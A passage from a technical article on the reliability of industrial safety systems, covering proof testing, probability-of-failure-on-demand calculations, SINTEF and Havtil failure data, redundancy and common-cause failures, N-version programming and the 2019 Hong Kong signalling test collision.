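The same total delay determines how far a light curtain (a row of light beams that detects a hand) must be from a press. The PROFIsafe description assumes that a hand moves at up to 2 metres per second. With a response time of 0.1 seconds, the curtain must be at least 20 centimetres from the danger, and further away if it can't detect a single finger.

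### Safety functions that need power to act

The shutdown valve closes if the controller fails, the cable breaks or the compressed air runs out. A deluge system, which sprays water over burning equipment, needs powered pumps, as does a reactor's emergency cooling. A blown fuse or cut cable can disable the deluge system without anyone noticing until there is a fire.

The controller's response to faults also becomes a problem. Every response described so far switches the outputs off, which would stop a fire pump from supplying water. Siemens therefore warns that the systems in its 2013 manual suit only processes in which an immediate shutdown endangers nobody. Rockwell Automation likewise limits its controller's certification to applications that are safe without power.

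A spring can close a shutdown valve when the signal is lost, but a deluge pump needs a signal and power to start, so designers have to safeguard both. They pass a small current through the start circuit, too weak to start the pump, so that a broken wire raises an alarm. They provide batteries for the controls and often a diesel engine for a second pump. The pump may also have to run for hours beside the fire, with enough fuel and water, whereas a shutdown valve only has to close.

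Some of this equipment could instead act when it loses power. A deluge valve, for example, could open whenever its current stopped, as long as the water stayed under pressure. But every power cut would then soak the plant, and water can damage electrical equipment, so designers often accept the harder arrangement, in which the valve needs current to open.

Some devices have to keep running to be safe. After a burner's flame goes out, for example, its fan may have to keep blowing to clear unburnt gas, so a message full of zeros could wrongly stop it. The PROFIsafe communication protocol therefore has a separate flag that orders a device into its own safe state, and the device sends a flag back to confirm that it has complied.

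## Hidden failures, self-diagnosis and proof tests

The shutdown valve in the overpressure example may stand open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it seizes in its second year, the gas flows as before, the controller passes its self-tests, and the operators have no sign that the vessel has lost its protection. They find out when someone tests the valve or when it fails to close in an emergency. The reliability of a rarely used safety function therefore depends on how often such failures occur and how long they stay hidden.

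### Safe, detected and undetected failures

SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, publishes a handbook of failure rates for offshore safety equipment. Its authors, Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, divide the failures that matter into three groups:

- A safe failure triggers the equipment when there is no hazard, or keeps it in its safe state.
- A dangerous detected failure leaves a component unable to act on a demand, but an automatic check finds it as soon as it occurs.
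- A dangerous undetected failure has the same effect, but only a test or a demand reveals it.

Minor defects, such as a small leak that does not yet stop a valve from closing, fall outside all three groups.

The same fault can be safe in one design and dangerous in another. For example, a power cut closes a shutdown valve but disables a deluge pump.

The table gives some of the handbook's rates, in failures per million hours. The valve is a spring-closed shutdown valve, and its last figure follows from the other rates.

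| Component | Safe | All dangerous | Dangerous undetected | Diagnostic coverage | Safe failure fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position switch | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5% | 41% |
| Pressure transmitter | 0.58 | 1.36 | 0.48 | 65% | 75% |
| Flow transmitter | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 65% | 79% |
| Level transmitter | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 70% | 82% |
| Shutdown valve | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 5% | 49% |

Diagnostic coverage, the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, differs widely between transmitters and valves. The controller can compare a transmitter's live reading with those of neighbouring instruments, and the transmitter's electronics can check themselves. A valve that stands open all year gives almost no sign of whether it would close.

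The safe failure fraction counts safe failures as well as detected ones:

safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + all dangerous)

The safe failure fraction matters because IEC 61508 offers designers a route in which it helps determine how much redundancy a function needs. A higher fraction can save the cost of a second valve. Critics object that a designer can raise it by making the equipment worse. Suppose somebody adds a part to the shutdown valve that closes it for no reason 4.7 times per million hours. The safe failure fraction rises from 49 to 75 per cent, but the valve still has 2.3 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, and the only change for the plant is more spurious trips. Diagnostic coverage does not have this flaw, because its calculation leaves out safe failures.

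### From a failure rate to a probability of failure on demand

A proof test is a periodic physical test that looks for hidden failures. It has nothing to do with mathematical proof. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ the time between proof tests. Assume for now that each test finds every hidden failure and that staff repair it at once, so the equipment starts each interval in working order. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is then

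1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation holds as long as λt is small. The probability climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. An emergency can come at any moment in between, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average height of that line, which is half its peak:

PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

A valve might have 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, or about one in 57 years. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), its PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 8.8 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing it every two years instead doubles the PFD to 1.8 × 10⁻², which drops the valve to SIL 1.

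The formula also shows how much self-diagnosis helps. The pressure transmitter in the table has 0.88 detected dangerous failures per million hours. If staff take three days to replace a transmitter after an alarm, these failures disable it for about 0.006 per cent of the time. The hidden failures are only about half as frequent, but with yearly tests they disable it for 0.21 per cent of the time. Without diagnostics, all the dangerous failures would be hidden and would disable it for 0.6 per cent of the time. This benefit depends on somebody responding to the alarm, or on the controller shutting the plant down automatically.

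Two of the formula's assumptions may not hold in a real plant. It assumes a constant failure rate, but valves corrode and seals harden with age. It also assumes that emergencies occur independently of failures, but if dirt in the gas blocks the vessel's outlet, the same dirt may already have jammed the shutdown valve.

### What a proof test misses

Proof test coverage is the fraction of hidden failures that a test finds. The rest persist until a more thorough test, an overhaul or a replacement restores the equipment completely. If that happens at intervals of T, and C is the proof test coverage, Ottermo and colleagues give the PFD of a single component as

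PFD ≈ C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λT/2

If the yearly test on the same valve finds 90 per cent of hidden failures and the other 10 per cent persist for ten years, the failures it finds contribute 0.0079 to the PFD and those it misses contribute 0.0088. The total is about 1.7 × 10⁻², so the valve is now only SIL 1. The missed failures contribute more, despite being fewer, because they stay hidden ten times as long.

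More frequent testing does little about this. Monthly tests would cut the first term to 0.0007, but the second would stay at 0.0088, so the valve would barely reach SIL 2 even with 120 tests. The average also hides a steady rise in the PFD, which with yearly tests goes from about 0.009 in the first year to 0.025 in the tenth.

A coverage of 90 per cent can be hard to reach. The handbook attributes 45 per cent of shutdown valves' dangerous failures to valves that fail to close, 40 per cent to valves that close too slowly and 15 per cent to valves that leak when closed. A technician who only checks that the valve eventually shuts could therefore miss more than half of these failures. Finding the rest requires timing the closure and measuring leakage. Sensor tests have similar gaps. Feeding an artificial signal into the electronics, for example, does not reveal a blockage in the small pipe that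 connects the transmitter to the vessel.

Some faults escape every routine test. *The Updated PDS Method With a Focus on Systematic Failures* (2006) gives the example of a software error introduced during an update to the program logic that appears only on a real demand. (PDS is SINTEF's method for calculating the reliability of safety systems.) A routine test will pass each time if the error affects only combinations of inputs that the test doesn't use.

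### Partial stroke testing of valves

Closing a shutdown valve completely usually stops production, so operators want to do it rarely. A partial stroke test moves the valve through a small part of its travel and back while production continues. This shows that the valve has not seized open, but not that it can close fully, close in time under full flow, or seal tightly.

The handbook's valve has 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour, and we assume that a monthly partial stroke test finds 60 per cent of them.

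| Test programme | PFD |
|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.0101 |
| Full test every year, partial test every month | 0.0045 |
| Full test every two years, partial test every month | 0.0086 |

The partial tests roughly halve the PFD. An operator can also use them to halve the number of full shutdowns and still have a lower PFD than before. The calculation assumes that the full test finds everything the partial tests miss, and the 60 per cent figure is also an assumption. If the true figure were 30 per cent, the PFD for the last programme would be 0.0144.

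Engineers disagree about whether a partial stroke test counts as a proof test or as automatic diagnosis. If it counts as diagnosis, a coverage of 60 per cent would raise the valve's safe failure fraction from 49 to 78 per cent, which could reduce the redundancy required. Ottermo and colleagues reject counting it as diagnosis in normal cases. They cite a suggestion that an automatic test should run at least 100 times as often as demands occur to qualify. A monthly test on a valve that faces one demand in ten years would just pass, at 120 times, but it is far too infrequent by the standard of ordinary diagnostics, which run every few minutes or seconds. They therefore treat it as a proof test with reduced coverage. This is more cautious, since a valve that sticks the day after a partial stroke test can stay stuck for a month.

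A partial test can shut down the plant if the valve travels too far, so some operators don't use the test equipment. A mechanical stop can prevent the excess travel, but the valve then cannot close fully if an emergency arises during the test.

### Failures that testing causes

A technician who tests a pressure transmitter usually closes a small valve to isolate it from the process. If the technician forgets to reopen the valve, the transmitter keeps reporting the trapped pressure, which may look normal. *The Updated PDS Method With a Focus on Systematic Failures* describes a similar case, in which a detector stays in bypass mode after a test.

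Such a mistake disables the function until the next test. If it happens after a fraction p of tests, it adds p to the PFD, however often the tests take place. Suppose staff leave the valve from the first example disabled after one test in 200. Its PFD rises from 0.0088 to 0.0138, and it no longer meets SIL 2. Testing every month would not remove the extra 0.005, because each test gives staff another chance to make the mistake. An independent check that the equipment is back in service would help more.

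Tests also take time. If production continues while the function is out of action for d hours, each test adds d/τ to the PFD:

PFD ≈ λτ/2 + p + d/τ

More frequent testing makes the first term smaller and the last one larger. Their sum is lowest when τ = √(2d/λ). For a two-hour test and the same failure rate, that is 1,414 hours, or about two months. Testing more often than that would make the function less dependable, even if nobody made a mistake.

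### Where SINTEF's failure rates come from

All these calculations need a value for λ. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021) notes that the process-industry standard, IEC 61511, requires data from similar devices in a similar operating environment. SINTEF's handbook draws on 54 facilities run by seven operators, mostly offshore in Norway. Their topside equipment, which is on the platform rather than on the seabed or in the well, had accumulated more than 3 billion operating hours. Equipment specialists and operating staff reviewed some 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders by hand and decided whether each failure was dangerous and whether it was hidden. λ is then the number of failures divided by the operating hours.

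Ottermo and colleagues found 248 dangerous undetected failures on 1,846 shutdown valves in 92 million hours. That would give 2.7 failures per million hours, but the published rate is 2.3 because they gave two facilities with disproportionately many failures only a quarter of their normal weight. Those failures typically had one recurring cause or a doubtful classification. For level transmitters, they also removed ten failures that had a common cause or kept recurring, and counted the remaining 57.

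There is a case for such adjustments, because one plant's recurring fault is weak evidence about equipment elsewhere. But recurring faults occur, and a plant designer cannot know that the next plant will be free of them. With yearly tests, the adjustment lowers a valve's PFD from 0.0118 to 0.0101.

The differences between plants are larger than that. Undetected failure rates for shutdown valves range from 1.1 to 6.9 per million hours across plants, although the highest figure rests on only eight failures. With yearly tests, the lowest rate gives a PFD of 0.005 and the highest gives 0.030, so the same kind of valve would be SIL 2 in one plant and SIL 1 in another. Size explains part of this. Valves of up to one inch have 1.3 undetected failures per million hours, and those above 18 inches have 7.0. Operating conditions also matter. For example, some level transmitters assume an average liquid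 density and cause problems when the density varies.

The evidence is thinnest for the controller. Ottermo and colleagues had little operating data on control logic and relied particularly on expert judgement and manufacturers' figures. Failure data are hard to collect because failure rates are low. At the 1.13 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour in Siemens' worked example, 1,000 controllers running for ten years would produce about one dangerous failure.

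*APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a pilot in which operators send SINTEF failure data on gas detectors and shutdown valves in a standard machine-readable form, so that SINTEF can update the handbook with less manual work. The presentation gives no new failure rates, but newer rates may follow.

### Test results from the Norwegian shelf

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, collects the results of proof tests from every production operator on the Norwegian continental shelf. Havtil's *Risikonivå Utviklingstrekk 2025* gives the numbers of tests and failures for each type of equipment. The table below shows the share of all tests that failed and the average of each installation's failure share, with every installation weighted equally.

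| Equipment | Tests in 2025 | Failures | Share of all tests | Average of installations | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.29% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Fire pumps (start test) | 5,069 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.76% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% |
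| Deluge valves | 1,940 | 22 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Pressure relief valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% |

Riser valves shut the pipes between the seabed and the platform, blowdown valves release gas from equipment in an emergency, and downhole valves close a well below the surface. Havtil averages the failure rates of individual installations and compares the result with the norm. By that measure, riser, blowdown and deluge valves exceeded the norm in 2025. Downhole valves met it, but their failures as a share of all tests were above the norm. Their three-year average has been above the norm since 2013, according to Havtil's *Sammendragsrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026). The riser figures are sensitive to single failures because an installation carries out only 19 tests a year on average, so one failure adds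 about 5 percentage points to its failure rate.

If the tests find every hidden failure, these percentages are about twice the PFD. A test takes place at the end of an interval, when the probability of a hidden failure has reached its peak of λτ, and the average over the interval is half that. Riser valves that fail 1.6 per cent of tests therefore have a PFD of about 0.8 per cent. The percentages also depend on how often each operator tests, and Havtil has not assessed the effect of different intervals.

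The intervals between tests have probably grown. Tests of fire detectors fell from 58,407 in 2013 to 33,004 in 2025, and operators attribute part of the recent decline to changed test intervals. With a constant failure rate, longer intervals should cause a larger share of tests to fail, but the share dropped from 0.20 to 0.13 per cent. This suggests that the detectors have become more reliable, although changes in reporting or in the number of detectors could also have contributed.

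Doing a yearly proof test six months late raises the PFD for that interval by half. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations almost doubled in 2025, to its highest level since 2015. The backlog in safety-critical work fell slightly, but several installations still missed their own deadlines for it.

### Predicted and observed rates

Ottermo and colleagues often find that failure rates from manufacturers or certificates do not match operating data. Manufacturers tend to leave out failures that stem from installation, commissioning or operation, partly because they cannot control them. The calculation in IEC 61508 also leaves out these systematic failures. SINTEF's method includes them because it is meant to predict how equipment will perform in the field. A calculation that omits them will usually be too optimistic, because new faults keep appearing.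 Past faults may still overstate future ones, since a plant can eliminate a systematic fault once it finds the cause.

Even failure rates estimated from field data have proved too low. Between the 2013 and 2021 editions of the handbook, the undetected failure rate rose from 1.9 to 2.3 per million hours for shutdown valves and from 1.0 to 1.9 for level transmitters. Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase for valves to the inclusion of more facilities, so it does not show that valves got worse. It still matters to a designer because, with yearly tests, it raises a valve's PFD from 0.0083, which is SIL 2, to 0.0101, which is just inside SIL 1.

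Havtil's results are roughly consistent with the handbook's failure rate. At that rate, a valve tested yearly should fail about 2 per cent of its tests, and riser valves failed 1.6 per cent, averaged across installations. This is weak support because the test intervals are unknown and Havtil's data mostly exclude failures that staff discover between tests.

The same rates show which parts of a safety function matter most. Suppose a chain has one pressure transmitter, one controller and one shutdown valve, each with a yearly test that finds every failure. The controller's rate comes from Siemens' example and is treated here as a rate of hidden failures.

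| Part | Hidden failures per million hours | PFD | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.48 | 0.0021 | 17% |
| Controller | 0.0113 | 0.00005 | 0.4% |
| Shutdown valve | 2.3 | 0.0101 | 82% |
| **Total** | | **0.0122** | |

The handbook separately counts the solenoid valve that releases the valve's air, and including it would make the valve's share even larger. The controller's figure comes from a manufacturer and may be too low, but it would have to be about 200 times too low before the controller contributed as much as the valve. Testing the valve every six months would cut the total by 0.005, which is 100 times the 0.00005 reduction from a perfect controller. A formal proof checker would take the controller's place. Even if it never made a mistake, the function would fail on about one demand in 82, because the transmitter had stopped measuring correctly or the valve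 did not close.

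## Redundancy, voting and common-cause failure

The shutdown valve accounts for most of the overpressure function's PFD, so an obvious remedy is to put a second valve in the same pipe. Either valve can then stop the gas if the other sticks. This works well against failures that affect one valve at a time, but much less well against a cause that affects both, such as cold hydraulic oil or a mistake in the maintenance procedure.

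### Four voting arrangements

Engineers describe redundancy by how many channels are needed to bring about the safe state. Two valves in series are "one out of two", or 1oo2, because closing either one is enough. Three pressure transmitters are 2oo3 if two of them must indicate high pressure. The table compares four arrangements of identical channels that fail independently. As in the single-valve calculation, each channel has a hidden dangerous failure rate (λ) of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a proof-test interval (τ) of one year.

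| Arrangement | Hidden failures it tolerates | Spurious trips | PFD | PFD in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0 | One false signal causes a trip | λτ/2 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 1oo2 | 1 | About twice as many as 1oo1 | (λτ)²/3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo2 | 0 | Very few, since a trip needs two false signals at once | λτ | 1.8 × 10⁻² |
| 2oo3 | 1 | Very few, for the same reason | (λτ)² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

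The 1oo2 formula comes from the same averaging as before. At time t after a test, each valve has failed with probability λt, so both have failed with probability (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the test interval. Multiplying the two valves' average PFDs would give 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because both valves are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the yearly test. Staggering the yearly tests by six months would reduce the PFD to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The 2oo3 arrangement fails if any two of its three channels have failed, and there are three such pairs, so its PFD is three times that of 1oo2.

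A 2oo3 arrangement is therefore somewhat less dependable than 1oo2 and needs a third instrument, but plants buy it because it avoids spurious trips. Suppose a plant has 200 automatic trips, each transmitter sends a false signal twice per million hours, and staff repair a faulty transmitter within three days. False signals would shut the plant down about 3.5 times a year with single transmitters and about seven times a year with 1oo2. With 2oo3, they would shut it down about once in 330 years if the false signals are independent. A technician can also take one of the three transmitters out of service for a test while the other two still protect the vessel. SINTEF's PDS method calculates lost production as well as safety, according to Lundteigen (2007).

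Voting suits sensors because the controller receives all their signals. Valves act directly on the flow, so designers set the voting logic by how they arrange the valves in the pipework. Two valves in series give 1oo2, since closing either one stops the gas, and two in parallel give 2oo2, since both must close.

### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also take out its redundant partner. It splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. For a 1oo2 pair, the shared part behaves like one extra valve that nothing backs up:

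PFD ≈ (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With no shared failures, the pair in the example has a PFD of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and is 86 times as dependable as a single valve. A beta of 5 per cent raises the PFD to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is still SIL 3 but only 16 times as dependable as one valve. A beta of 12 per cent raises it to 1.15 × 10⁻³, which drops the pair to SIL 2, and shared causes then account for about nine-tenths of its failures on demand. These figures leave out a small reduction in the independent part.

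A third valve in series would hardly change this. In the simple beta model, a shared cause disables every channel, so the third valve removes only the contribution from independent failures and leaves a PFD of 1.05 × 10⁻³. SINTEF's version of the model is less pessimistic because it allows a shared cause to disable only some of the channels.

Beta therefore often determines the result, but designers rarely have the data to calculate it. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes a checklist in IEC 61508 with about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as separation, training and environmental control. The score gives a beta of 0.5 to 5 per cent for controllers and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Even at 10 per cent, the highest value, the pair in the example has a PFD of 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, so it would count as SIL 3 whatever answers the designer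 gave.

### SINTEF's study of maintenance records

Hauge and colleagues wanted to estimate beta factors from operating experience in the oil and gas industry, which had mostly relied on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations, covering three to four years at each. SINTEF staff and specialists from each site classified the failures in meetings of three to five days. They recorded a common-cause event when two or more components of the same type failed from the same root cause and staff found the failures at about the same time, typically in the same round of tests.

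| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | In common-cause events | Suggested β | Earlier β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

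The earlier values come from SINTEF's own 2013 handbook. The suggested values are roughly two to four times as high, but they do not follow directly from the counts. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues tried three estimators, and none gave 12 per cent.

| Estimator | Calculation | β | PFD of the pair in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failed valves that belong to common-cause events | 68 ÷ 279 | 24% | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
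| The same, but with each of the 12 events counted as only two failures | 24 ÷ (211 + 24) | 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Probability that another particular valve in the group has failed, given that one has | Depends on group size | 16% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

The simple share probably overstates beta for a pair, because if one cause disables 19 valves across a plant, a given valve's partner may not be among them. Counting each event as two failures understates beta, because it treats the loss of 19 valves like the loss of two.

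The third estimator tries to correct for the size of each event. If Y is the number of components that fail in an event and n is the number in the group, then

β = Σ Y(Y − 1) ÷ [(n − 1) Σ Y]

Hauge and colleagues demonstrate it on level transmitters, of which 41 failed singly and 13 failed in three events of nine, two and two. They assumed groups of nine, the size of the largest event, because the records did not show how the transmitters were grouped. This gives (72 + 2 + 2) ÷ (8 × 54), or 18 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed group size, since groups of 20 would have given 7 per cent, close to the old handbook value.

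They gave most weight to the third estimator, which put shutdown valves at 16 per cent, but lowered that figure to 12, partly because valves generally had lower estimates than detectors and transmitters. The 12 per cent is therefore a judgement, but there is stronger evidence that 5 per cent was too low, since even the most lenient count gives about twice that.

However, all three estimators share a weakness. Most shutdown valves in the study worked alone, and the team counted simultaneous failures even when the valves belonged to different safety functions. Valves in different places may share fewer causes than two in the same pipe, or there may be so many more of them than in a pair that large events dominate the count. The study also omitted failures that shared a cause but surfaced in different test intervals, which would make beta too low. It did not cover controllers, because few had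 failed and the sites had not labeled them usably.

Beta also varied widely around the average from site to site. For shutdown valves, it ranged from 5 to 40 per cent, which would put the PFD of the example pair anywhere from 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.6 × 10⁻³. Some of that spread may be chance, because there were only 12 events. Hauge and colleagues therefore provide a checklist for adjusting the average to a plant's own defences. Their example multiplies 12 per cent by 0.79 to get 9.5 per cent, which would return the pair to SIL 3 without any change to the valves. The safety level in this case depends on how an assessor grades such things as the training of maintenance staff. SINTEF revised its beta values again in the 2021 handbook that supplied the failure rates above.

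### What disabled several components at once

In the largest event among the shutdown valves, 19 valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. In another, a site had 11 valves that opened on loss of power where it needed valves that closed. Six more were unsuited to their task and deteriorated immediately, and another six closed too slowly because temperature changes had altered the thickness of the hydraulic oil. Hauge and colleagues attribute roughly 45 per cent of the shared causes to design, 35 per cent to operation, maintenance and modification, and 20 per cent to the environment. These shares depend partly on subjective weighting because they also count single failures that could have affected other valves.

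One installation's riser valves closed properly at normal pressure, so all of them would have passed a proof test at that pressure. But a corroded gasket and a defective spring kept them from closing at low pressure, when they also have to close because low pressure can indicate a leak.

Maintenance staff caused some of the other events. In one, they set the measuring range of three pressure transmitters the wrong way round. In another, someone forgot to turn the nitrogen supply back on after work on a deluge system, so no water would have come through. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test and then failed again two years later. Nobody had investigated the cause properly. Hauge and colleagues also found that staff often operated a slow valve repeatedly until it closed fast enough, then put it back into service.

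During a fire at one facility, several valves closed too slowly because they all depended on one hydraulic power unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. The designer knows that the valves share this unit, so the calculation should include it as a component with its own failure rate instead of covering it with beta, which is for shared causes that the designer can't list in advance.

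### Experience from nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have collected data on common-cause failures for much longer. The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) pools records from nine countries with 202 reactors, nearly half the world's total. It compares similar components that perform the same function in the same system of one plant, which avoids the SINTEF study's problem of counting valves that do not back each other up.

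*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events in about 209,000 group-years (one group-year is one group of components observed for a year), or about one event per group every 95 years. Many of these events only impaired the components. In 173 events, every component in the group failed, which is about one complete failure per 1,200 group-years. Emergency diesel generators had a higher rate, with 36 complete failures in 7,259 group-years, or about one per 200.

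Beta can't be calculated from these totals because the published table leaves out the independent failures. Chatri and colleagues found that complete failures came mainly from human actions in design or operation, not manufacturing defects, which agrees with SINTEF's account of the causes in the Norwegian records. Among 142 events with signs of a weak safety culture, the actions of plant staff and inadequate procedures accounted for about 77 per cent. That share doesn't apply to the whole database, since the analysts chose these events for their human element. But it illustrates how redundancy fails, as the same people often use the same procedure on every channel. Chatri and colleagues therefore recommend having different people test and maintain different channels.

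Staggered tests can help too. If staff test one of two valves every six months and check the other as soon as they find a fault, a shared failure stays hidden for half as long, which halves its contribution to the PFD.

Five of the database's ten events in digital control equipment disabled every channel, compared with 8 per cent of events across all equipment. Ten events are too few for a reliable rate, but a high share would not be surprising, because redundant computers often run the same software.

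### Diverse equipment

Diversity means using different methods to perform the same function, so that one cause is less likely to make both channels fail. A plant might measure the level in a tank with both radar and a pressure sensor at the bottom. If the liquid's density changes, the pressure sensor gives a wrong level but the radar is largely unaffected.

Hauge and colleagues consider diversity worthwhile for level measurement, where no single principle works well in all conditions. They expect less benefit for valves and pressure transmitters, which behave more consistently. Diversity also complicates maintenance. With more types of device on site, technicians work on each type less often and may make more mistakes.

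The Norwegian events suggest another limit. Valves from two manufacturers might not both have had the gasket that corroded. But if the order had specified valves that open on loss of power, both manufacturers would have supplied the wrong kind. Cold oil could also have slowed both valves.

### Programs written by separate teams

Identical programs share every error, so running a second copy gives no protection against software faults. N-version programming tries to solve this by having several teams write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, point out that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software. Physical wear can cause separate parts to fail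 at different times, but there is no comparable reason for design faults in different versions to be independent.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 programs written separately from one specification would fail independently. Each program ran a million automated tests, according to the embedded-systems writer Ganssle, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level.

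Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about it. The original conclusion concerned only one programming problem. It rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but it did not show that several versions are no better than one. Supporters could still argue that a vote among three versions is better than a single version at a reasonable cost. That argument depends partly on the advantage of voting growing as the individual programs improve, and other data suggest that it may not grow.

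Programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be only (E[θ])². The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

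Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on one in 10,000. The second program still reduces failures tenfold, much like a redundant valve with a beta of 10 per cent. Designers can improve on this if the teams use methods that tend to fail on different inputs. As in the CLEARSY controller, an error in the shared specification still affects every version.

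The cost of writing several versions of a program long confined N-version programming mainly to safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people have begun to experiment with many versions written to one specification. Versions from a single model may well contain the same errors, so the experimenters still need to measure how often the versions fail together.

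### The Hong Kong test collision

Redundancy can also add a fault that a simpler system would not have. On 18 March 2019, two trains without passengers collided on a crossover, where trains change tracks, at Central station in Hong Kong. They were taking part in a drill with a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan Line. One was entering the station at 19 km/h and the other was leaving at 31 km/h. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital for checks and left the same day.

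According to the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the territory's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), the contractor's usual design had two computers to control each zone, one active and one fully synchronised standby. The new system had a third, which would take over if both failed. The railway operator, MTR, had asked for the third computer in order to meet strict targets for keeping trains running.

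A fully synchronised third computer might have copied whatever corrupt data had caused the other two to fail. To avoid such a common-cause failure, the designers left six kinds of route data out of the updates that the active computer sent to the third every 100 milliseconds. The omitted data included the "conflict zones" that only one train may occupy at a time. After taking over, the third computer had to rebuild these zones from live track signals and its own stored data.

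A programming error from a software change in July 2017 prevented the rebuilding routine from running. When the drill simulated the loss of both main computers with 34 trains on the line, the third computer took over. Its data lacked the conflict zone at the Central crossover, so it let two trains enter. Without a third computer, the loss of the other two would normally have stopped the trains, which is the safe state, but the third kept them moving without part of their protection.

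The error had gone unnoticed for 20 months because this part of the program mattered only after two other computers had failed. The contractor had never fully simulated a takeover by the third computer with trains on conflicting routes. When investigators ran the same software in simulators after the accident, it again failed to prevent the collision. EMSD also found that the risk assessment had not fully covered the third computer, although it was a non-standard addition.

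An independent assessor had warned MTR in February and again in March 2019 that weaknesses in the software process made an unsafe incident unacceptably likely. But the assessor's remit covered passenger service, not readiness for tests with trains. MTR postponed the opening by six months and continued the drills. The delay grew after the collision, and RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) gave 2025 as the earliest date for the new system.

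Extra software checks between October 2018 and early March 2019 had also missed the error. The design documents listed some kinds of data that the third computer would not receive but did not mention the conflict zones, so the people checking the software had no written requirement that the computer rebuild those zones.

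## Errors in specification and software

Every copy of the Hong Kong signalling program contained the fault, so a new computer running it would have made the same mistake. A systematic fault like this recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Comparing two copies of the program doesn't reveal it, and a routine proof test rarely does.

A systematic fault has no failure rate of its own. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that only its inputs arrive at random. Suppose a safety program makes a mistake if two gates open within the same 10-millisecond cycle. This never happens in a cell with one operator, but it might happen every few months on a busy line with many operators. The program is the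 same in both places, so a failure rate measured in the cell doesn't predict the rate on the line.

### The causes of 34 control-system incidents

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) sorts 34 control-system incidents by primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists the percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
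|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In 22 of the 34 incidents, the primary cause existed before the equipment went into service. The incidents included a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases and a drilling rig that listed.

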